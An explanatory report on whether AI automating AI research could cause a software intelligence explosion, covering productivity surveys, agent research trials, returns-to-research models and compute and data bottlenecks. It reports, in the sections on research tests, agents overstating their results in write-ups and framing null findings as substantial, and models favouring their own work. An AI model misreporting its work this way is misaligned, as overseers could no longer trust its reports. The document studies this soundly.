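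METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but the results were unreliable. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, METR (2026) reported in a February update. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, and if they stay away, the measured speed-up will be too low. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is larger than its data show. The refusals are some evidence that AI had become more useful, though they could also mean that developers just find it more pleasant to work with.

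Because a good trial is so hard to run, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and published the results in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI had made tasks go three times as fast, but the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the value question was worded. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement.

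Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. March 2025 was in the middle of METR's trial, in which AI made developers slower. The two results could both be right, since they come from mostly different people doing different work, but the difference is still a reason to treat the respondents' other answers with caution.

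METR found further reasons to doubt the survey's estimates. Its own employees, who know how badly people misjudge these gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2 percent of the people METR contacted by email replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

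On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, because the answers varied enormously and an employee's pay does not change with the value of their work.

In early 2026, AI plausibly raised the true value of technical workers' output by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Staff at leading labs may gain more because they have better models and more compute to run them, but their own estimate of a fourfold gain is probably too high. AI progress probably speeds up by less than workers' output does, because researchers have to wait for experiments. Using engineers' reported gains, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

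### Tests of whole research projects

The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown quickly. Anthropic cites METR's measurements, which are based on how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude models, that length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. These are software tasks with a clear goal, whereas a research project may require someone to decide what the goal should be and when to give up on it.

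In one impressive example of AI running a project, Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work in April 2026 on whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

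But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could tell after each experiment whether they were making progress. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research with no score to optimize. They chose two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the agent the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on its language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and further credits for computing. The agent could use the web but could not look up the answers, because the papers were not yet public. The human teams then reviewed the agent's papers as if for NeurIPS.

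The authors rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their ideas were close to those the authors had tried. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, found no effect, and presented this as a substantial finding. The agents in both runs dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

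The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. Many of the reviewers' complaints matched those the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text when they should have designed better experiments. They finished early and spent less than half of the $3,000, so more time or money would probably not have helped much.

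Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on it, and many human researchers would fail to produce a conference paper in six days. Even so, the agents' failures were not just due to a lack of time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own coding tool, and saw nearly all the same faults.

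A test by Epoch AI suggests that the lack of a number to aim at only partly explains the agents' results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had not seen the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could measure how well their ideas worked because the aim was to improve another model's performance.

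In the full report of the same name, Owen (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the improvement that the human technique had produced, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the technique.

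The comparison is demanding, because Epoch chose a successful technique from all the ideas that people in the field had tried, and a typical researcher with the same budget might well have missed it too. But a lab that hopes to replace its researchers with AI needs the AI to come up with good ideas. The test also helps explain why agents can do so well at speeding up a program and so badly at research. An agent may be able to find hundreds of small improvements to a program by trial and error, whereas a new training technique may show little sign of progress until most of it is in place.

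OpenAI's most striking example of AI building AI is hard to judge because few details are available. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously post-trained the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. In Kirgis and colleagues' more modest account of OpenAI's claim, Sol helped with the work and saved researchers several weeks. They point out that the 81-page system card for these models does not mention Sol's role.

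*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six of the newest models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would expect of an employee, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard tests. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

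On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is worrying for any plan to let AI judge its own research. Epoch studies AI trends and does not train leading models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to work at a lab that does. But the faults are similar to those Kirgis and colleagues found in older models.

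### What the labs could measure

Most published figures measure activity, such as code, tokens and hours of running time. Cunningham and colleagues list three more informative measures that labs could feasibly share. The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the lab, which measures the results of research directly. If efficiency began growing much faster while staff and compute grew at their usual rate, AI would be a likely cause.

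They would also like to know how labs divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models to do research. If AI were replacing researchers, a lab would spend more of its budget on running models and less on salaries. Finally, they suggest recording what share of a lab's technical advances came from AI. Someone would have to decide who deserves credit for each advance, but even a rough count would be a better measure of automation than the share of code written by AI.

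METR recommends that labs continue to survey their staff but ask about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers and productivity researchers, who may judge a colleague's gain more soberly than the colleague would. To give people a reason to answer honestly, it suggests offering them money to give up AI for a month and then actually taking AI away from some of them.

Researchers could track where automation is spreading by rating the same tasks from Epoch AI's list every few months. A rise in the ratings for deciding what to work on, and when to abandon it, would be much stronger evidence that AI was taking over the research itself than a rise in the ratings for coding, which would be no surprise by now.

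## When does the loop speed itself up instead of fading out?

AI progress accelerates when the gains from each round of self-improvement outweigh the growing difficulty of the next. Economists modelled this balance for human researchers long before AI could write code, and most recent work on an intelligence explosion starts from their equation.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research makes a whole economy more productive. Applied to AI, it gives the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves:

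dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. Whether progress can sustain itself depends on the two exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta).

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

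The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the percentage growth rate, which we get by dividing both sides by *A*:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ ÷ A^β

If β were zero, a team of fixed size could improve its algorithms by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take about 1.4 times as long. A team that needed 12 months for one doubling would need 17 for the next and 24 for the one after that.

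Labs have avoided this slowdown by adding researchers. How many they need depends on the returns to research, *r* = λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2, so a lab that doubles its staff gets 1.2 doublings of efficiency, a factor of about 2.3, before progress falls back to its old pace. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from the record of human research, before any lab has automated research.

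### What changes when AI supplies the labour

Suppose AI can do all the research. The amount of research labour then depends on how much compute, *C*, a lab uses to run AI researchers, and on how efficiently they run:

L = C · A

When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

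Better algorithms now have two opposite effects on the growth rate. They raise it through λ, because they supply more labour, and lower it through β, because the remaining ideas are harder. If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, growth accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is below 1, growth slows, and if *r* is exactly 1, growth stays constant.

Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, Ord's *r* is 1.1, while the ratio used here, λ/β, is 1.2. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but they aren't otherwise interchangeable.

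Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the balance in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. A lab starts with enough chips to run one researcher, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the one before.

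In Jones's equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.4 (*r* = 0.8) | λ = 0.5 (*r* = 1) | λ = 0.6 (*r* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% longer | The same | 7% shorter |
| Second doubling | 6.4 months | 6 months | 5.6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7.9 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
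| Tenth doubling | 11.2 months | 6 months | 3.2 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 84 months | 60 months | 45 months |

The time the second doubling takes differs by less than a month between the first and last columns, so a lab would have trouble telling early on whether its progress would explode or fade. By the tenth doubling, when algorithms are about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, the lab in one of these columns is improving more than three times as fast as the lab in the other.

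The value of *r* determines whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last, but the size of the change depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 13 percent less time than the last, instead of 7 percent.

*r* also doesn't determine how fast progress is when automation begins, so a fading loop can still produce a great deal of progress before it becomes slow. If automation multiplied a lab's research labour by ten, progress would immediately become four times as fast at λ = 0.6, whatever happened afterwards. Forethought calculates that if efficiency takes a month to double the first time and *r* is only 0.7, efficiency still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

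Extra chips also make progress faster, but they don't change whether it speeds up or fades out. At λ = 0.6, a lab with twice the compute improves its algorithms about 1.5 times as fast, but each doubling still takes 7 percent less time than the last.

### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate *r*, researchers need to know how fast some kind of software has improved and how fast the effort behind it has grown. Forethought, a research nonprofit, relies mainly on image recognition, where the efficiency of training doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

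Estimates for other kinds of software vary widely:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and allocation problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing a typical 28 percent yearly improvement in algorithms by 7 percent yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

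Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers by judgement. They think *r* could be up to twice as high if we count improvements made after a model's initial training, and perhaps twice as high again if we count new abilities as well as efficiency. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to run on fixed hardware. The final range includes both speeding up (*r* above 1) and fading out (*r* below 1), and it depends more on the adjustments than on the measurements.

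Most of the underlying estimates come from Erdil and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, also from Epoch AI, explains that the chess data are much better than the rest. Developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test each proposed change and record how much it improves the program's play. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests and converted the gains in playing strength into savings in computing time. They estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, just over one standard error below the threshold.

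For image recognition and three of the other fields, the only data available was an average rate of improvement over several years, which amounts to a single data point per field. Epoch AI therefore gives the most weight to the chess result, which has better data behind it, while Forethought prefers image recognition because it is closer to modern AI. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true *r* could be on the other side of 1.

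Research seems to yield much higher returns in software than in the economy as a whole. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.32 for the United States economy and got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. If returns to AI research were that low, automating it would produce a burst of progress that soon faded.

Newer estimates are somewhat higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) counted published papers in image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, the most relevant field, with a 90 percent range of about 1.1 to 3.2. The range for one of the other fields starts at 0.4.

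But Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. They estimated that efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 per year, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If compute makes up two thirds of the effort and staff one third, total effort grew at about 1.15, which puts *r* for language models at about 0.96, just below 1. The estimate was 1.9 when they measured effort by papers.

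Chan and colleagues average the values from the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. This is a much stronger acceleration than in the table above. However, a λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, contrary to Jones's assumption. Data that give only an average rate of progress can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β much more reliably than either number separately, so the 76 percent figure is less reliable than the estimate of *r*.

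### Why *r* is so hard to measure

Counting the researchers who contributed to an advance is difficult because language models use techniques from image recognition, and companies use ideas from universities. Ho and Whitfill point out that academic research probably grows more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of *r*. But a count that is too broad will include many people whose work had no effect on the field.

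Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem. In many cases, no measure of research effort they tried fitted the record of progress significantly better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. That assumption is implausible, so the result shows how little we can learn about λ from the available data.

The estimates also mix different kinds of efficiency. The step L = C · A assumes that greater efficiency lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, so *A* should measure how efficiently a model runs. Most of the AI data measure training efficiency instead. More efficient training can give a lab a more intelligent model rather than more copies, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it would take to match a more intelligent one. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, the usual estimates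 of *r* are too low.

The estimates could also be too high, because researchers had more computing power every year. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for fixed experiment compute divides all their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1. However, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting results from two models of how far research labour can replace compute.

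Jones's equation also may not hold at such speeds. Economists have tested it on economies that grow by a few percent a year, whereas an automated lab might multiply its research labour many times over in a year. The equation sets no limit on how much work can be done in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to run.

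Finally, *r* can't stay above 1 forever. As algorithms approach the best that a fixed stock of chips allows, extra research achieves less, and *r* falls towards zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect this limit to lie just above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. It also argues that the sooner full automation comes, the more likely *r* is to still be above 1 at that point, because researchers will have used up fewer possible improvements.

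An *r* above 1 is plausible for AI software but far from certain. The estimates based on published papers favour it, while the chess data and the figures from OpenAI put *r* slightly below 1, even before any correction for fixed compute.

### A condition for partly automated research

The test of whether *r* exceeds 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a broader condition that also works while people do part of it. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

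return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The first factor, the return to research, is the same as *r*, except that research effort now combines human labour, AI labour and experiment compute. The second factor measures how much more research a lab can do when its AI gets better. The third measures how much better the AI gets when algorithms become more efficient.

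If AI did all the research, and doubling efficiency doubled the amount of research, the second and third factors would multiply to 1, and the condition would be *r* > 1, as before. Today's AI does only part of the work, so improving it has a weaker effect. Suppose algorithms that are 10 percent more efficient eventually let a lab do only 5 percent more research. The return to research, *r*, would then have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate by itself.

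### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use existing data to estimate how close AI labs are to meeting this condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

One estimate of the return to research assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The figure for effort is based on the growth of staff and computing power at leading labs. Since efficiency and effort grow at the same rate, the return is 1.

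To estimate how capability responds, they look at how ECI scores rise with training compute. The elasticity is about 6.5, so each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, because it also doubles effective compute.

These two values determine how large the remaining factor must be. With a return of 1, a lab must double its research effort for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. The 4.5 points it gains from one doubling must therefore double its research effort, which requires a continuous rate of 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, per point. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

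To estimate how much engineers have actually gained per point, the economists start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start of this period, and take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported at face value. That works out to about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

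### How each input could be wrong

The return to research depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that rate disagree. The next table assumes research effort grows threefold a year and varies only the growth of algorithmic efficiency, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
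|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (a higher estimate for all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, the threshold falls below the generous 9 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. This doesn't make a self-sustaining loop likely, because the result combines that estimate with a productivity gain that is probably exaggerated. But changing one uncertain number is enough to reverse the conclusion.

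The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Labs have recently begun to run far more AI agents, so effort may be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. But dividing one growth rate by the other works only when both are steady. If effort has just jumped and the discoveries haven't arrived yet, the calculated return will be too low.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the response of capability the best measured of the three factors, but a rise in test scores may not bring an equal rise in research ability. They also cite evidence that algorithms for initial training have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until a lab had more training compute to use it with. But labs may have developed such algorithms only because their compute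 was growing, and might look for different ones if that growth stopped.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much each point raises research effort. The fourfold gain was self-reported by staff using Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. With the gain of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in METR's survey, each point would have raised research effort by only about 2 to 4 percent.

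Even if the estimated fourfold gain for human researchers is correct, total research effort would not quadruple, because labs also need compute for experiments. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort, roughly its share of model training costs in one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A fourfold gain in labour would then raise total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

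But these figures are all averages over more than a year, and the latest point may have been worth much more than the first. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 17 percent, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising. Their result is therefore better evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period than that it is too weak now. Chan and colleagues accept that past gains fell short of the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

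The same factor can be estimated without asking staff how productive they feel. Research on the trade-off between better models and more computing time suggests that one ECI point helps about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. The effect on research depends on how much AI labour contributes to it, which should roughly equal AI labour's share of research spending if a lab spends its money well. A lab that spent a fifth of its research budget on running AI researchers would gain 3 to 6 percent per point. To gain 15 percent, it would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on them. This is only a rough check, because labs don't publish this share and the trade-off comes from two studies of different tasks and older models.

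In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the model's assumption for how better AI affects the speed of algorithmic progress, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Other loops, and accelerations that run out

Cheaper AI labour could add a second loop. If AI finds ways to run models more efficiently, the lab can run more AI researchers, who can then make both running and training more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues show that the two loops together could produce acceleration even if the main one were too weak alone, but they think the second loop is currently weak. In tests on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first but had almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour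 cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly.

Revenue could create another feedback loop, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds those inputs fixed, so it excludes this loop. AI progress as a whole could therefore speed up even if the software loop would fade without new hardware.

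An acceleration can also be real but temporary if AI improves only some of the algorithms a lab depends on. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Amdahl's law limits savings of compute as well as time. If AI can improve only a process that uses half of the training compute, overall efficiency can never more than double, however quickly the first gains come. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with the low-level code that runs on chips, but some of these improvements have a low ceiling. If a lab's chip code already runs at half of its maximum possible efficiency, no AI can make it more than twice as fast.

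## Could a shortage of computing power, data or human judgement stop it?

A software intelligence explosion would multiply a lab's research labour without giving it any more chips. The lab could run short of computing power, good training data or, until AI can judge research well, people to make the decisions. Computing power is the most serious worry, because experiments need it and nobody knows how far better thinking can replace them.

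### Can extra researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. A farmer with few tractors can hire more workers, but a bus company with few buses gains little from hiring more drivers. If compute and research labour are substitutes, a lab with more researchers can learn as much from fewer experiments by designing them more carefully. If they are complements, the extra researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

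Tom Davidson sets out the compute objection, and his reply to it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses the CES production function, an economic formula that covers both cases ("CES" stands for constant elasticity of substitution). Applied to AI research, it reads

speed of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is compute and *L* is research labour. Both equal 1 today, and so does the speed of progress. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when ρ is above zero and complements when it is below zero. At zero, the formula becomes √(*KL*), so ten times the labour always makes progress about 3.2 times as fast.

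When ρ is negative, extra labour can speed up progress only up to a limit. As *L* grows, *L*^ρ approaches zero and the speed approaches 2^(−1/ρ). In Davidson's example ρ is −0.2, so the limit is 2⁵, and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about 32 times as fast as today. The table applies the formula to other values, with compute fixed.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
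|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 times as fast | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

With ten times the labour, the rows differ so little that a lab could not tell from its early gains which one it was in. Critics at Epoch AI used −0.4, a value from American manufacturing. Estimates from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. A lab would not stay at the ceiling for long, because new ideas would keep getting harder to find and more labour would no longer help.

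### What the labs' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the trade-off between computing power and staff using data from AI labs rather than estimates from factories. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. They then looked at how each lab's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They wanted to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Compute and staff are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

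The simplest model estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, which suggested that they were very good substitutes. A second model, which counts experiments instead of raw compute, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

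The models disagree because one uses the price of chip time and the other uses the cost of a useful experiment. Suppose chip time becomes ten times cheaper while a lab's largest training run grows a hundredfold. A useful experiment might have to be about 1 percent of the size of that run, because smaller ones don't reliably show what will work. Each such experiment then needs a hundred times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The lab spends more on compute relative to staff. In the first model, this is because compute has become cheaper and can substitute for staff, whereas in the second it is because the experiments the lab can't do without have become more expensive.

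Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The second has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab's research compute was always one third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, research compute rises in step with training compute, and the number of large experiments a lab can run never changes. A model that uses training compute to explain research compute would then probably find a close link, whatever the labs had done. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs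 at only 10 percent.

The conditions for an explosion depend heavily on the choice of model. If the inputs are good substitutes, *r*, the returns to research, must exceed 1. At an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three to correct for fixed compute. If the inputs are complements, acceleration would continue only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since progress would then have sped up even with a fixed team of human researchers.

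### Davidson's reply

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply well to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a capability explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to show weaker bottlenecks over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

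The factory estimates also count only the number of workers, while AI researchers could become more intelligent and think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, better researchers can get much more out of the same chips.

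Davidson's most important point is that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, a lab can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same hardware, so the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips doesn't. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't let a lab run more of those. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This shows that the shortage was not crippling, but the number of researchers also grew over that decade, and their extra work may have hidden some of its effect.

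Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. Abundant AI labour could tune every part of a lab's software, stop failing experiments early and find ways to learn from smaller ones. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent savings. A lab would also need only one way around the shortage to work. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement about what clever researchers could do, and he accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

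A low ceiling is also hard to reconcile with labs' demand for chips. The formula treats both inputs alike, so at −0.4 unlimited chips could make today's researchers only about six times as productive. Compute at the leading labs has grown much faster than staff for years. If labour and raw compute were such strong complements, extra chips should be nearly worthless by now, but labs are still buying as many as they can. The low ceiling makes more sense if the scarce input is large experiments, since their number has not risen sharply.

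A fixed supply of chips would also limit the size of the final training run. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this could be a serious obstacle, since some of the best past techniques were useful mainly because labs kept training larger models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) largely concedes the point. It says that if algorithms improved only half as fast at a fixed training scale, the estimate of *r* would also halve, which "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.

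Ho's and Davidson's estimates are closer than their arguments would lead a reader to expect. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute will at some point rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Ho, who leans towards the view that bottlenecks are strong, gives about 15 percent for software progress of the same size.

Better statistics on past spending are unlikely to settle the matter, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. A lab could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how many useful ideas each group produced. It could also test how often techniques that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. If they usually do, a lab can replace large experiments with small ones. But a full-scale test costs as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run it. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham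 and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### How much progress really comes from better data?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so the figure includes improvements in data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of it. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its architecture and training set-up are almost identical to those of Meta's Llama 2, which came out two years earlier, yet it performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions similar to the tasks used to test models.

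Millidge acknowledges that he is relying on experience in the field and has no detailed evidence. He proposed a simple check of his view by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports an experiment of this kind that combined seven model designs with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The newest data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, while the newest design cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

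These models were very small, so they had little room for useless facts and gained the most from carefully chosen text. Many design improvements are meant to keep huge training runs from breaking down, and their value can't be seen in small runs. The test consisted mainly of easy multiple-choice questions. The ratio could therefore be quite different at a leading lab, but a lead of more than threefold is hard to dismiss.

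If data did drive much of past progress, an explosion might stall. Most of the gains in Patel's experiment came from better ways of selecting text from the same stock of web pages, and a lab can filter out the junk only once. The historical estimates of *r* would then reflect easy gains that will not recur.

However, AI might be good at choosing data. In a comment reported in Patel's article, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt says many of these improvements seem like ones automated researchers could find by training small models on different data and comparing the results. AI can also write new training examples and build practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the result. Ho thinks better environments might allow progress despite limited training compute, because they don't obviously depend on ever larger training runs.

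### Can AI make data better than people can?

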